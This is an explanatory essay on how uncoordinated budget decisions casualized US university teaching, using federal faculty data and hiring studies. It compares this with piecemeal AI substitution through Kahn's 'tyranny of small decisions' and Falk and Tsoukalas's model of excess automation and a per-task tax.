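# How small budget decisions can displace people: academic casualization and AI

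## What is academic casualization, and why compare it with AI?

Academic casualization is the shift of university teaching from permanent posts to temporary, part-time or otherwise insecure ones. In 1987, just over half of the faculty at US nonprofit colleges and universities held a full-time post that was permanent or could become permanent. By 2023, fewer than a third did.

John Cross and Edie Goldenberg, in the best-known study of academic casualization in the United States, found that nobody had planned it. This is relevant to artificial intelligence because organizations can also hand work to AI one cost decision at a time. If small decisions remade a profession without anyone intending it, they might also reduce the number of people able to notice and correct an institution's mistakes.

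### Tenure, and the posts outside it

The traditional academic career in the United States begins on the tenure track. A university hires a professor for a probationary period of several years, after which senior colleagues and administrators review the professor's research and teaching. The professor then either receives tenure or normally has to leave. Tenure is a permanent appointment that the university can end only for stated causes, such as serious misconduct or a financial emergency.

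Few other jobs offer anything like tenure. Its defenders say it protects academic freedom, because a tenured professor can publish an unwelcome finding, fail a well-connected student or vote against the dean's budget without risking their job. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which has long campaigned for tenure, holds that everyone who successfully completes probation should have it. *Data Snapshot* (Colby, 2025) states that position and gives the most useful summary of the federal employment figures.

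A contingent appointment is a teaching post that cannot lead to tenure. Full-time contingent faculty often have titles such as lecturer or instructor, and in fall 2023 about 85% of them had renewable annual or multiyear contracts. Part-time faculty, usually known as adjuncts, tend to teach by the course. About 76% of part-time contingent faculty had nonrenewable contracts lasting less than a year. Some colleges have no tenure system, and Colby counts their full-time teachers as contingent even if their jobs are secure in practice. These teachers made up 6.5% of all faculty in 2023.

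Under shared governance, faculty take part in decisions on curriculum, hiring and academic policy. They usually do this through department votes, committees and an elected faculty senate, while a president runs the institution and a board has the final legal say. Faculty check the administration when they turn down a weak degree program, reject a poor appointment or ask where the money went. This takes time, knowledge of the institution and some safety from reprisal. A tenured professor normally has all three, while an adjunct on a one-term contract may have none of them and may not have a vote.

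### How the US workforce changed

Colby combines two federal sources into one series that starts in 1987. It covers teaching staff outside medicine at public and private nonprofit institutions that grant degrees.

| Type of appointment | Share, 1987 | Share, 2002 | Share, 2023 | Headcount, 2002 | Headcount, 2023 | Change in headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, tenured | 39.1% | 26.1% | 23.1% | 256,923 | 272,603 | +6% |
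| Full-time, tenure-track | 14.0% | 11.3% | 8.7% | 110,856 | 102,815 | −7% |
| Full-time, contingent | 13.8% | 14.3% | 19.7% | 140,476 | 232,154 | +65% |
| Part-time | 33.1% | 48.4% | 48.6% | 476,462 | 573,500 | +20% |

Taken together, full-time tenured and tenure-track faculty fell from 53.1% of the total in fall 1987 to 37.3% in 2002 and 31.8% in 2023. Contingent faculty rose from about 47% to about 68%. (Fewer than 1% of part-timers have tenure or could get it.)

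Between 1987 and 2002, almost all the growth in the contingent share of faculty came from part-time posts. After 2002, the part-time share stayed flat, and full-time contingent posts gained the share that tenure lost. The familiar picture of adjuncts replacing professors therefore fits the earlier years better.

The figures for the earlier years are less certain than a number like 53.1% suggests. Up to 2001 they come from the National Study of Postsecondary Faculty, a sample survey with margins of error. From 2002 they come from a census, the human resources part of the Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS), which every institution in the federal student-aid programs has to complete. About three-quarters of the total fall in the tenured and tenure-track share came between 1987 and 2002, a period that spans both sources, so some of it could reflect the change of method. The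 downward direction is clear, though, because the census alone records a further drop of 5.5 percentage points.

The headcounts matter most for the comparison with AI. From 2002 to 2023, the number of tenured professors nationally rose by nearly 16,000, while the number on the tenure track, which supplies future tenured professors, fell by about 8,000. Together, the two groups gained 7,639 posts. The whole faculty grew by about 196,000, so roughly four in every hundred added posts carried tenure or a path to it. The tenured share fell because most of the growth was in other posts.

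The national pattern is not one of mass dismissal, although net totals can hide local losses. One university may have left a retiring professor's post empty in the same year that another opened a new one. If tenured and tenure-track faculty had kept their 2002 share, there would have been about 441,000 of them in 2023, some 66,000 more than there were. If casualization displaced people in those two decades, it was largely in the sense that a growing system did not create secure posts it might have created.

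The 68% figure depends on how Colby counts teachers. Each person counts equally, whether an adjunct with one evening class or a professor with a full load, so contingent teachers presumably do less than 68% of the teaching. Colby also includes people whom colleges report as teaching staff "without faculty status", whom many other reports leave out. They are nearly 12% of the total and almost all part-time, so including them raises the contingent share. Colby treats graduate students separately because many institutions cannot say reliably which of them teach. The number with teaching or research duties rose 40%, from 235,633 in 2002 to 329,912 in 2023. Adding those who teach their own classes would, by contrast, make the move away from tenure look larger than the 68% suggests.

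The contingent share of faculty varies widely by type of institution. At associate's colleges, which mostly offer two-year degrees, about 83% of faculty were contingent in 2023, and 65% were part-time. At the universities that do the most research, the contingent share was about 51%, so even there tenured and tenure-track professors had become a slight minority.

### The latest figures, and a British comparison

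The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the agency that runs IPEDS, released provisional staffing data for fall 2024 in January 2026, according to its *This Week In IPEDS (TWII)* (2026). The AAUP's *Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession Now Available*, which presents a survey that closed in March 2026, still gives the fall 2023 shares in its headline numbers.

A more recent private survey suggests a change in this trend. *Colleges made deep staff cuts while adding tenure-track faculty last year* (Unglesbee, 2026) describes August 2026 data from the College and University Professional Association for Human Resources (CUPA-HR). Tenure-track headcount rose 7% in 2025, the biggest increase since at least 2016. Full-time staff fell 6.6% and part-time staff fell 23.9%, as colleges cut budgets under pressure from enrollment and disruptions to federal research funding.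 "Staff" here means all non-faculty employees, from administrators to hourly workers.

The CUPA-HR survey differs from the federal census in method, coverage and terminology. It compares headcounts on November 1 of successive years and uses only institutions that reported in both, at least 954 of them in the previous edition. *Turnover in the Higher Education Workforce* (Johnson and Schneider, 2026) reports that 1,078 institutions took part in CUPA-HR's 2025–26 surveys. *Faculty in Higher Education Survey Methodology, 2025-26* describes the detailed faculty survey, which covered 171,283 tenure-track faculty at 795 institutions. That is somewhat under half of the national number of such faculty in Colby's figures. CUPA-HR uses "tenure-track" for both professors who already have tenure and those still on probation, so the 7% covers both.

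It may be too early to call this a reversal. A 7% rise nationwide would mean about 26,000 more tenured and tenure-track professors in one year, over three times the net gain of the previous two decades. CUPA-HR recorded a rise of 1% the year before. The two accounts also disagree about part-time staff. For 2024, CUPA-HR's earlier edition reported a fall of 8%, while Unglesbee reports growth of about 21%, and neither explains the gap. The discrepancy is a good reason to wait for the federal census for fall 2025 before relying heavily on the faculty figure, though it does not discredit that figure.

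*Higher Ed's Workforce Is Shifting. What Comes Next?*, a blog post from Innovative Educators, a company that sells student-support services, reports CUPA-HR figures showing that full-time faculty off the tenure track grew by 2.1% in 2025 and adjuncts by 0.9%. If the 7% rise for tenured and tenure-track faculty is nonetheless right, applying all three rates to the fall 2023 headcounts lifts the tenured and tenure-track share from 31.8% to about 33%, which would undo roughly a fifth of the decline since 2002. The more striking change in 2025 may be that cuts reduced the number of staff, who have no tenure system.

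Casualization also happens outside the United States. Times Higher Education's *What's casually cast aside?* (2015) cites a report by the University and College Union, the main union for British academics, which found more than a third of the UK academic workforce on fixed-term contracts. The figure is over ten years old and comes from an organization that campaigns on the issue. It also can't be used to rank Britain against the United States, because it excludes lecturers on open-ended contracts, while Colby's 68% includes American lecturers on similar contracts if they have no route to tenure. But it does show that insecure academic work became common under a different system of employment, so the peculiarities of American tenure cannot be the whole explanation.

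Casualization may not have been an accident. The same article cites Rudy Fichtenbaum, then president of the AAUP, who had argued that it served a purpose: business interests wanted trained workers more than educated citizens, and insecure faculty were less able to resist. Times Higher Education left open whether it was that deliberate. Cross and Goldenberg's finding suggests it was not, and the comparison with AI depends heavily on which account is closer to the truth.

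### The comparison with AI

When a department assigns a course to a lecturer instead of a professor, it saves money immediately and the course still gets taught. Nobody has to decide how many tenured professors the university or the country should have, but each such choice slightly lowers the proportion of teachers with the security and standing to question the administration. AI substitution, which means having AI do work that a person did or would have been hired to do, could follow the same pattern. A manager might leave a vacancy unfilled because software now covers most of the job, which saves money in that manager's budget. If many managers do the same, the organization ends up with less oversight capacity without anyone having made an overall decision. Oversight capacity is people's skill, time, information and authority to detect errors and stop or correct them.

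The university half of this comparison is partly documented. Federal counts provide about as strong evidence as workforce statistics can that the tenured share of faculty has fallen since 2002. Research has found that nobody planned the decline, though Fichtenbaum, for one, would dispute that. It is harder to establish that the decline weakened faculty influence over their institutions. Colby writes that reliance on contingent faculty weakens academic freedom and faculty governance, but a count of appointments cannot demonstrate that, and the AAUP has a stake in the answer.

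With AI, there are early signs of the pressure that could displace people, but much less evidence of displacement itself. More than half of the college employees in a 2025 CUPA-HR survey, cited by Johnson and Schneider, had taken on extra duties to cover for colleagues who had left. *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use* (Whitford, 2026) describes an AAUP report in which many of the faculty who use AI do so grudgingly, to cope with shrinking institutional support. Casualization and AI are connected here because overstretched people are passing work to AI after losing the help they once had, though neither source shows AI taking anyone's job.

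Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. No one has shown that separate decisions to use AI will lead to this, or even to a general loss of oversight. The link between university staffing and AI is also an inference, since no published study appears to make the whole comparison. An obvious weakness in the comparison is that an adjunct who replaced a professor was still a person in the classroom, who could notice that something was wrong even if speaking up was risky. Substituting AI can remove that person altogether. The loss of human checking could then go further than it did in universities, unless the AI or the remaining people can do the checking instead.

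## Did anyone decide to make university teaching insecure work?

Probably nobody decided to make teaching insecure across American higher education, and few universities seem to have planned it. But department chairs, deans and provosts made many smaller decisions, such as whether to refill a retired professor's post, and some of them could see that these decisions were making teaching jobs less secure. Researchers disagree about whether this was an accident or a strategy.

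### One hiring decision, step by step

Suppose that in August, three weeks before classes start, a psychology department finds that its introductory course has sixty more students than expected. It needs two more sections. The department chair could ask for a permanent post, a continuing position in the budget that needs approval to create or refill, or hire somebody by the course.

In *An Emerging Grounded Theory of Faculty Hiring Processes in Unionized Comprehensive Universities*, Lounder (2015) traced both routes by interviewing 28 people at three universities that focus on undergraduate teaching. For a permanent post, the chair of a department takes a request to the dean who runs its college. The dean can reject it, question it or send it on to the provost, the university's chief academic officer. At one university, human resources, the finance chief and the president also had to sign.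 The department then forms a search committee, advertises, brings several candidates to campus and makes an offer. For a tenure-track professor, the whole process took one to two years.

Hiring by the course skips nearly all of those steps. One chair told Lounder that he didn't need to go to the dean "or to anybody", and a provost at another university said, "I don't even sign off on part-time help." The chair looks at a few CVs, has an informal conversation and fills the section. At the first chair's university, the money came from the dean's budget, and he could count on it whenever enrollment justified the class. The commitment is also easy to undo. CUPA-HR reports that 70% of institutions cancel courses with low enrollment and don't pay the adjuncts who were going to teach them.

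In the AAUP's 2025–26 survey, median starting pay for part-time teachers was $3,121 a course, so the two extra sections would cost about $6,200. Nearly 70% of the institutions that hire by the course gave these teachers neither retirement nor medical benefits. Faculty on nine- and ten-month contracts earned an average salary of $105,657 in 2024–25, according to the National Education Association's *Faculty Pay After the Pandemic* (2026). Thirty years at that salary comes to about $3.2 million before benefits or raises.

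That comparison is unfair to the professor, who also teaches other courses, does research, advises students and sits on committees. The average also includes senior ranks, so a new hire would normally cost less. But in August the chair has two classes without a teacher, and a new professor would arrive a year too late to teach them.

The stopgap then tends to last. Chairs in Lounder's study preferred to rehire a part-time teacher who had avoided poor student evaluations, because a new search was a nuisance. Lounder calls part-time hiring a "release valve" because it lets a department cover its classes without the struggle between chair, dean and provost over a full-time post.

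Late enrollment explains only part of this hiring. AGB, the association of university governing boards, cites a report that many institutions hire contingent teachers within days of the start of term. But Lounder's interviewees mostly played down such emergencies. They said they could predict enrollment months ahead, and all three universities kept a regular pool of part-timers to meet the demand they expected. Hiring adjuncts every year for a course that always fills looks more like a staffing policy than a reaction to events, even if nobody wrote the policy down.

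### What Cross and Goldenberg found

The best evidence that nobody was in charge comes from *Off-Track Profs* (Cross and Goldenberg, 2009). Cross and Goldenberg visited ten elite research universities, public and private, and asked leaders and staff how they hired teachers off the tenure track.

*The Ominous Rise of the Adjuncts* (Black and O'Connor, 2009) reports that presidents, provosts and deans did not know how much of their university's teaching was done by contingent faculty. Department chairs and their staff knew about appointments in their own departments, but not the total. Job titles differed so much between departments that it was hard to separate teachers from researchers, postdocs, graduate students or visiting professors. When somebody asked for figures, the university compiled them for the occasion, with what Cross and Goldenberg called "fictitious precision".

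Some of that guesswork presumably ends up in the federal staffing census. Cross and Goldenberg thought the true number of contingent teachers might be higher than reported.

Black and O'Connor conclude that nobody set out to create casualization and nobody actively maintains it. Cross and Goldenberg, whom Lounder quotes, are more careful, writing that growth in contingent faculty at elite universities "is not always the result of conscious policy" and "often emerges as a by-product of other initiatives". By their account, some universities or deans may have done it on purpose.

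Administrators lower down can also make deliberate choices even if no one knows the total. A dean who turns down six requests for professors in a year knows about those six, though the provost may not know how many lecturers the university employs.

### Why separate decisions pushed the same way

Departments' uncoordinated decisions mostly did not cancel each other out, partly because many departments faced the same incentives. They might have if one department had added professors while another added lecturers.

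Under responsibility-centered budgeting, each college or department keeps its income and pays its own costs. A college that opens another section of a popular course receives the tuition, pays a teacher, and can spend whatever is left, so it has more to spend if it pays the teacher less. A history lecturer interviewed for *Here Today, Gone Tomorrow?* (Hearn and Deupree, 2013) estimated that their classes brought in three times their salary in tuition.

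Cross and Goldenberg disliked this kind of budgeting because it treats the parts of a university as separate businesses. Philo Hutcheson, a historian of the faculty who reviewed their book in the AAUP's *The Toll Road to Contingency*, gives the example of an engineering college that depends on the English department to teach its students to write. If each unit considers only its own budget, neither has much reason to pay for what the other needs.

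At one university Lounder studied, hiring closely followed the budget rules. Its ordinary colleges controlled their costs but did not keep the revenue they generated. When the state cut the university's funding, they dropped part-time teachers, even though those teachers' courses made money, because part-time pay was one of the few expenses they could cut quickly. The university's online and evening program, which had revenue targets and could spend much of what it earned, kept hiring part-timers. An associate dean moved every section of one heavily required course to 5:30 p.m. or later so that the program would pay for it, and he said the schedule had nothing to do with what students needed.

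Contingent hiring therefore does not depend on responsibility-centered budgeting. Colleges that didn't use it still found part-time teachers useful because they could dismiss them. But letting a unit keep its revenue gave it a reason to hire more part-time teachers, and the people who designed that arrangement were presumably thinking about income, not the future of tenure.

At elite universities, competition for famous researchers added to the pressure. A university that wants to rise in the rankings offers these researchers high salaries and very little teaching. Black and O'Connor report that Cross and Goldenberg found the tenure-track teaching load had halved over forty years while the number of tenure-track faculty stayed about the same. That alone would halve the number of courses these professors taught, and the undergraduate population was growing rapidly, so somebody else had to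 teach the remaining classes. By 2009, tenure-track faculty at elite universities taught less than half of lower-division credit hours in the arts and sciences.

Professors contributed to this change. Lounder describes an argument by William Massy and Robert Zemsky that tenure-track faculty, whose careers depend mainly on research, did not fight to keep the teaching they were losing. A professor who negotiates a lighter teaching load gets more time to write and leaves a small gap that a lecturer can fill.

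Moving back toward tenure is much harder. Black and O'Connor mention that the University of Virginia planned to hire 300 tenure-track professors at about $130,000 each a year in salary and benefits, or $39 million annually. Michigan planned to hire 100 junior professors at $100,000 each, plus $20 million to set them up. A university can move away from tenure one course at a time, but it has to approve this kind of spending openly and find the money in advance.

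### The case that managers chose it

Marc Bousquet, an English professor who helped lead a revolt over graduate students' job prospects in the 1990s, argues that casualization was not an accident. In *The Waste Product of Graduate Education* (2003), he writes that university management has carried it out since 1968, and that the result is a new system that works smoothly rather than a "system out of control." His later book, *How the University Works*, also treats the replacement of full-time tenured jobs with part-time temporary ones as deliberate policy.

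Bousquet's main evidence is what universities did when they had a choice. They eliminated professors' jobs when the professors took early retirement, and when they cut back on graduate student teachers, they hired part-timers and lecturers to replace them instead of professors. Most universities also limit how many years a graduate student can teach, which he interprets as a way to keep a supply of new, cheap teachers coming. He infers that universities wanted lower labor costs and were getting them.

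Bousquet's main target was a 1989 forecast by the economist William Bowen, a former president of Princeton, who expected about 1.25 academic jobs per candidate in the arts and sciences. Bousquet put the actual figure at 0.25 to 0.30. Bowen had assumed that universities always want more faculty and will hire them when they can afford to, and Bousquet thought this got their motives backwards. When Inside Higher Ed asked Bowen about the criticism, he agreed the forecast was badly wrong. He blamed cuts in state funding and the huge growth in adjuncts, and said that as far as he knew, nobody writing in the late 1980s had anticipated either.

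Bowen's answer is good evidence that the scale of the change surprised well-informed people, but much weaker evidence about intent, because a provost can refuse to fund a professor without forecasting the national labor market. Bousquet's argument doesn't rule out uncoordinated decisions, since many managers who each wanted to save money would have produced the same pattern without ever speaking to one another. He also attributes the key decisions to legislatures, administrations and accrediting bodies, and the number of separate organizations involved makes a single strategy less likely.

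Hutcheson takes a middle position. He finds it convincing that universities came to rely on contingent faculty through uncoordinated processes, but he worries that readers will stop there and not ask what beliefs shaped those processes. If administrators all think a university should chase prestige and outside money, they will make similar choices without a plan. He suggests that this ideology could also have a gendered side, because fields in which many women work, such as school teaching, tend to bring in less money than engineering. The influence of such beliefs would be hard to prove from hiring records, since people rarely write down an assumption that everyone around them shares, but it helps explain why so many separate decisions had similar results.

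Hearn and Deupree, whose research the TIAA-CREF Institute funded, describe how control over faculty posts moved up from departments to deans and provosts. From the 1950s through the 1980s, a department could usually expect to replace a retiring tenured professor with a new tenure-track one. After that, the decision rested with deans and provosts, who often wanted the flexibility to hire in other ways. Hearn and Deupree cite Fairweather's judgment that the result was a "conscious choice by academic leaders" to make the faculty cheaper and more responsive to the market.

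This fits fairly well with the uncoordinated hiring that Cross and Goldenberg describe. Deans and provosts tightened their control over expensive permanent posts but left chairs free to hire cheaply by the course. A chair who could not get a professor could therefore still easily cover the class. Senior administrators controlled the number of permanent posts and chairs controlled much of the hiring by the course, but it is not obvious that anybody controlled the ratio between the two.

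### Did the University of Southern California plan it?

James Moore, an emeritus professor and former vice dean at the University of Southern California (USC), makes one of the most specific accusations of central planning. In *The Rise of the Pseudo Faculty*, published by Minding the Campus, he calls what happened at USC a "managed outcome". In 2020–21, USC had 4,822 faculty who worked more than half-time, 31% of them tenured or on the tenure track, and another 2,435 who worked less.

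Moore's argument is mostly about votes. USC gave all its full-time contingent faculty a place in the Faculty Assembly in 2012, and the enlarged assembly voted in 2016 to add part-timers. Tenured and tenure-track professors became about 20% of the electorate. Moore says that a vice provost who had dealt with the Academic Senate since 1998 steered these changes, and that they weakened the tenured faculty and made it impractical for anyone to unionize. His point about unions depends on a 1980 case involving Yeshiva University, in which the Supreme Court held that professors with real managerial authority have no federal right to bargain collectively. If every teacher at USC takes part in governance, the university can argue that they are all managers and therefore don't have that right.

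This account does not show that anyone planned the shift in hiring, though it may be fair about how USC changed its voting rules. Moore says that rapid growth in contingent faculty helped bring about the 2012 change, so the administration may have taken advantage of a workforce that already existed. He cites no hiring target or internal memo, and he describes the national move to contingent teachers as a "broad market outcome". He is also a party to the dispute. In a comment under the article, he says he sent the chair of the trustees a list of administrators he thought should leave, with this vice provost at the top.

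### Testing the accounts

If nobody chose casualization, we would expect leaders to have been surprised when they saw the totals, and at least some of them to have changed course. If it was a deliberate strategy, we would expect to find targets, instructions or pressure from above to reduce the number of tenured professors. If many people each chose part of it with a fair idea of the result, we would expect administrators to have kept refusing permanent posts after seeing the figures, and no person or committee to have been responsible for the balance between permanent and insecure posts.

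*Report of Findings from Values, Practices, and Faculty Hiring Decisions* (Kezar and Gehrke, 2023) provides some of the most useful evidence, although its survey dates from early 2012. Kezar and Gehrke asked 157 academic leaders, all members of an association of arts and sciences colleges, why they hired faculty off the tenure track.

| Reason for hiring off the tenure track | Share calling it a medium or large factor |
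|---|---|
| Surges in enrollment | 74% |
| Positions to fill at the last minute | 71% |
| Administration wants lower operating costs | 68% |
| Tenure-track faculty on long leave or sabbatical | 51% |
| Replacing retiring tenure-track faculty at lower cost | 38% |
| Administration wants less reliance on tenure-track faculty | 17% |

The bottom row is evidence against Bousquet's view. If universities had a strategy of getting rid of tenure, more than a sixth of these leaders should have felt pressure to carry it out. Two-thirds said such pressure played no role at all. But the same people felt a great deal of pressure to save money, and over a third said that replacing retiring professors with someone cheaper was a significant reason for their hiring. An administration can therefore reduce tenure by insisting on lower costs, without ever mentioning tenure.

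The survey is also evidence against the idea that nobody knew. About 85% of respondents said their college tracked how many contingent faculty it hired each semester, and 97% said the provost was aware of the makeup of the faculty. Cross and Goldenberg found something very different. This may be partly because it is easier to tick a box saying that one tracks a number than to produce the number for a visitor. The institutions were also different, and the survey came a few years later. Even so, it is hard to believe that most of these leaders had no idea what was happening. About 62% said the contingent share at their own college had risen over the previous decade, while 86% thought the share should be 30% or less.

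There seems to have been much less accountability than awareness. Only a third of the leaders said their campus had a staffing plan. Four of the 157 said the faculty senate helped to set hiring priorities, and three said the trustees gave them feedback on their hiring. More than half said they had little or no time to reflect or gather information before making hiring decisions, but most also said they could usually strategize adequately. Kezar and Gehrke point out that these answers contradict each other.

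Individual cases show clearer signs of deliberate choice. At one of Lounder's universities, the union had won strong job protection for full-time contingent teachers who completed six consecutive one-year contracts. A department chair said that the administration often ended the appointments after about four years, whatever the department recommended, and later started a new series of contracts. If she was right, someone was timing the endings to avoid a permanent commitment. Lounder also describes research by Ronald Ehrenberg and Daniel Klaff on the State University of New York, where contingent posts replaced tenure-track ones as tenure-track salaries rose. That suggests managers were responding to salary costs, though it does not show what long-run effect they expected.

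The evidence seems to fit "many people chose it and nobody was answerable" better than either alternative. "Nobody chose it" reasonably describes the national total, and perhaps the total at many universities, but it is too generous to administrators who knew they were replacing permanent jobs with insecure ones. This conclusion is tentative because the survey covers only the leaders who chose to respond, and they may have been reluctant to report unflattering motives.

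Better evidence would come from records of the requests for permanent posts that deans and provosts turned down, their reasons, and what they did after seeing an accurate count of contingent teachers. If a university circulated that count and carried on as before, ignorance would be a poor explanation. If the problem was that nobody knew the total, an organization might avoid repeating it with AI simply by counting the jobs it gives to AI, but a count would not be enough if people knew the total and nobody had to answer for it.

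### Do the findings extend to community colleges?

Cross and Goldenberg studied some of the wealthiest universities in the country, but contingent teaching is most common at two-year colleges. Competition for star researchers can't explain much of it at colleges that employ few researchers. Black and O'Connor suspected that the rise in adjuncts at less wealthy institutions was driven more by finances than by rankings.

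Data on American colleges from 1988 to 2008 support that distinction. Hearn, Milan and Lacy (2012) found in *The Contingency Movement* that the share of faculty in full-time contingent posts leveled off or fell in every type of institution except the leading research universities, where it rose steeply from the mid-1990s. Hearn and Deupree found that institutions with less revenue per student were especially likely to hire part-timers, but not full-time contingent faculty. Poorer colleges and research universities were both moving away from tenure, but they differed partly in the type of contingent faculty they hired.

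Community colleges may also have chosen part-time teaching more openly. Lounder cites figures from Jack Schuster and Martin Finkelstein showing that part-time faculty at two-year colleges grew by 801% between 1969 and 1998. These colleges were expanding very quickly, mostly by adding part-timers rather than replacing professors with them. If part-time teaching made that expansion possible, it is hard to call it a by-product.

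The finding about uncoordinated hiring probably applies more widely. Lounder saw much the same thing at universities that were neither elite nor focused on research. Riffe (2018), in *Not a Foregone Conclusion*, a study of regional universities, agrees that the change happened without deliberate attention to its long-term effects, but considers purely financial explanations incomplete. Administrators also gave other reasons in the survey behind *Making the Best of Both Worlds*, where a third said they hired contingent faculty for specialized expertise and a professional perspective, as when a working accountant teaches an evening class. Lounder and Riffe both studied universities that award bachelor's degrees, though, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to two-year colleges.

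## How can sensible local savings add up to a loss for everyone?

When a department replaces a retiring professor with lecturers, it keeps the saving, but other departments also lose some of the professor's work. Economists call this an externality, which is a harm or benefit to someone other than the person making the decision. If enough departments make the same choice, all of them can end up worse off, even if each one calculated correctly.

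### The Ithaca railway

Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York, described a version of this problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca. The train was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather. In good conditions many people preferred to drive, fly or take the bus, so the train's fares did not cover its costs. The railway ended the service in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016).

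Each traveler decided only how to make one trip at a time. Someone who took the bus on a sunny day in June had no reason to think about whether the railway would survive, because one fare made no difference to it. But the railway had to decide about the whole line, and it judged demand by the fares it collected, while nobody asked the travelers whether they wanted to keep the line.

Kahn suggested finding out by having each person in the towns along the line work out how much they would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the train available. Someone who used it on four snowy days a year might have paid for ten trips to be sure it would be there. If people would have pledged more than they spent, the line was worth more to them than they paid in fares. A hundred people may each choose the bus, but it doesn't follow, in Kahn's words, that "those same consumers would have voted for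 that outcome".

Kahn had little evidence for this. He asked himself what he would have pledged and concluded that it was more than he had paid. Other commuters may have felt the same, but people can regret losing a train service without being willing to pay enough to keep it. If the pledges had totaled less than the cost of running the line, closing it would have been right.

Universities also provide things that people value but rarely use. *Text of Provost Nancy Cantor's Senate Assembly Speech* says that people at the University of Michigan were happier knowing that it still taught a lesser-known language, even if they never studied it. A budget based on enrollment counts only the students who take the class. Students who choose Spanish instead aren't asking the university to drop the other language, but it may do so if enough of them make that choice.

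### Twenty departments

Ithaca's travelers might have kept their train if someone had asked them to pay for it and collected the money. But people can also know exactly what their separate decisions will lead to and still have good reason to make them.

Suppose a university has 20 departments, each with a permanent post about to fall vacant. A department that drops the post and hires lecturers by the course saves $60,000 a year. But a permanent professor would also have done work that benefits the whole university, such as reviewing new degree programs and sitting on appointment committees. If that work is worth $90,000 a year and its loss is spread evenly, each department bears $4,500 of the loss.

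A department that drops its post saves 60 and loses 4.5, so it comes out 55.5 ahead, while the other 19 lose 85.5 between them. This gain is the same whatever the other departments do, because their cuts hurt it whether or not it makes one itself. All 20 therefore drop their posts. Each saves 60 but loses 4.5 from each of the 20 cuts, a total of 90, which leaves it 30 worse off than if nobody had cut.

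The departments making the cuts may not notice a problem for some time. After 13 departments have dropped a post, each of them is still 1.5 ahead, while each of the seven that kept theirs is 58.5 behind. The fourteenth cut puts all 20 behind, but a department that still has its post would gain by dropping it.

The general rule is short. Call the saving S, the total loss L and the number of departments N:

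- A department cuts when S is greater than L/N, its own share of the loss.
- The cut pays for the departments collectively only when S is greater than L, the whole loss.

With 20 departments and a saving of 60, a department will make a cut that leaves the departments poorer as a group whenever the cut causes a total loss between 60 and 1,200. With more departments, that range would be wider, because each department would bear a smaller share of the loss.

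The same process can also work well. If the shared work is worth only 40, perhaps because the committees met mostly out of habit, each department bears 2 of the loss from its own cut and again goes ahead, but this time every department ends up 20 better off. The incentives and the number of lost posts are identical to the first case, so the lack of coordination alone doesn't show that casualization was a mistake. We would also need to know what the lost work was worth.

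How widely the loss spreads matters too. If the department itself bore more than two-thirds of the 90, it would keep the post. The example also assumes that every cut does the same damage, which may not be true. A committee of ten can usually manage without one member but may stop working when down to three. Early cuts would then look harmless, as one missing fare did to the railway.

### The same trap with AI and consumer spending

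*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, March 2026) applies this reasoning to companies, with lost consumer spending as the externality. When a firm replaces workers with AI, those workers have less to spend, and most of the lost sales would have gone to other firms. The model does not cover oversight, so its results do not directly show whether anyone remains to catch an institution's mistakes.

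The model has one industry, one period and N identical firms, each of which chooses what share of its tasks to automate. AI does a task as well as a person and costs less. Displaced workers recover part of their lost income, for example through new jobs. Workers spend a fixed share of their income on the industry's products, while the firms' owners, in the basic version, spend none of their profits on them. The firms know all of this when they choose how much to automate.

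Let S now be the saving from automating one task and L the spending that the industry loses as a result. If automation costs nothing to set up, firms follow the same rule as the departments: each one automates everything when S is greater than L/N. Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a more realistic case in which each extra task is harder to automate than the last. If K measures how quickly that difficulty rises, then:

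- Each firm, acting alone, automates a share of (S − L/N) / K.
- The share that would give the firms the most profit together is (S − L) / K.
- The gap between the two is L × (1 − 1/N) / K.

The first is the equilibrium rate, which no firm wants to depart from on its own, and the second is the cooperative rate. The shares can't go below zero or above one.

One of their illustrations has seven firms. A person costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.30, so automating a task saves 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half their income in the industry, so each automated task reduces spending there by 0.35. The firm that automates the task loses only a seventh of that, or 0.05. With K set at 1, the firms automate 65% of their tasks, though 35% would have been best for them as a group.

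They are automating at nearly twice the efficient rate, and the formulas imply that this wastes almost three-quarters of the extra profit they could have made from AI. Workers lose too, with their total income falling by about 46% instead of 25%. The 35% rate is efficient only in that it maximizes profits. A planner who also cared about workers' incomes would automate less.

More competition widens the gap, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost spending. More productive AI also widens it. A firm with better AI can win customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when every firm adopts it. Falk and Tsoukalas point out that prices would fall too, so people's money would buy more, and they do not claim that better AI makes society worse off overall.

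### Why Falk and Tsoukalas favor a tax

Falk and Tsoukalas compare several policies by whether they change a firm's reason to automate one more task.

| Policy | Effect on the gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | None | People get the same payment whether or not a firm automates |
| Tax on capital income | None | Taking a fixed share of profit does not change which choice is most profitable |
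| Retraining | Narrows it | Displaced workers who find better-paid jobs spend more |
| Profit shares for workers | Narrows it | Some of the profit comes back to the industry as spending |
| Agreement among firms | Narrows it at best | Each firm gains by staying out or breaking the agreement |
| Tax on each automated task | Closes it | The firm pays for the loss it causes to others |

Retraining could close the gap if displaced workers recovered all their income. If they ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation.

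The tax on each task equals the part of the loss that falls on other firms, L × (1 − 1/N). With seven firms, the tax is 0.30, which doubles the cost of using AI and reduces automation to 35%. Under the same formula, a department in the invented university would pay 85.5 for dropping its post. It would then lose 30 by making the cut, so it would keep the professor. If the shared work were worth only 40, the charge would be 38 and the department would still gain 20 from the cut, so a correct charge doesn't prevent useful cuts.

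Setting the correct charge is the hard part. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a tax below the true external cost leaves some of the harm unpriced. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that even an imprecise tax would help, but a government would still have to find out how much each firm automates, and firms might move the work abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas also judge each policy only by its effect on this externality, without counting administrative costs. Kahn, who went on to regulate the airline industry, might have been wary of such a tax. According to Joskow and Noll in *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917‐2010*, he came to believe that policies meant to improve markets often made things worse.

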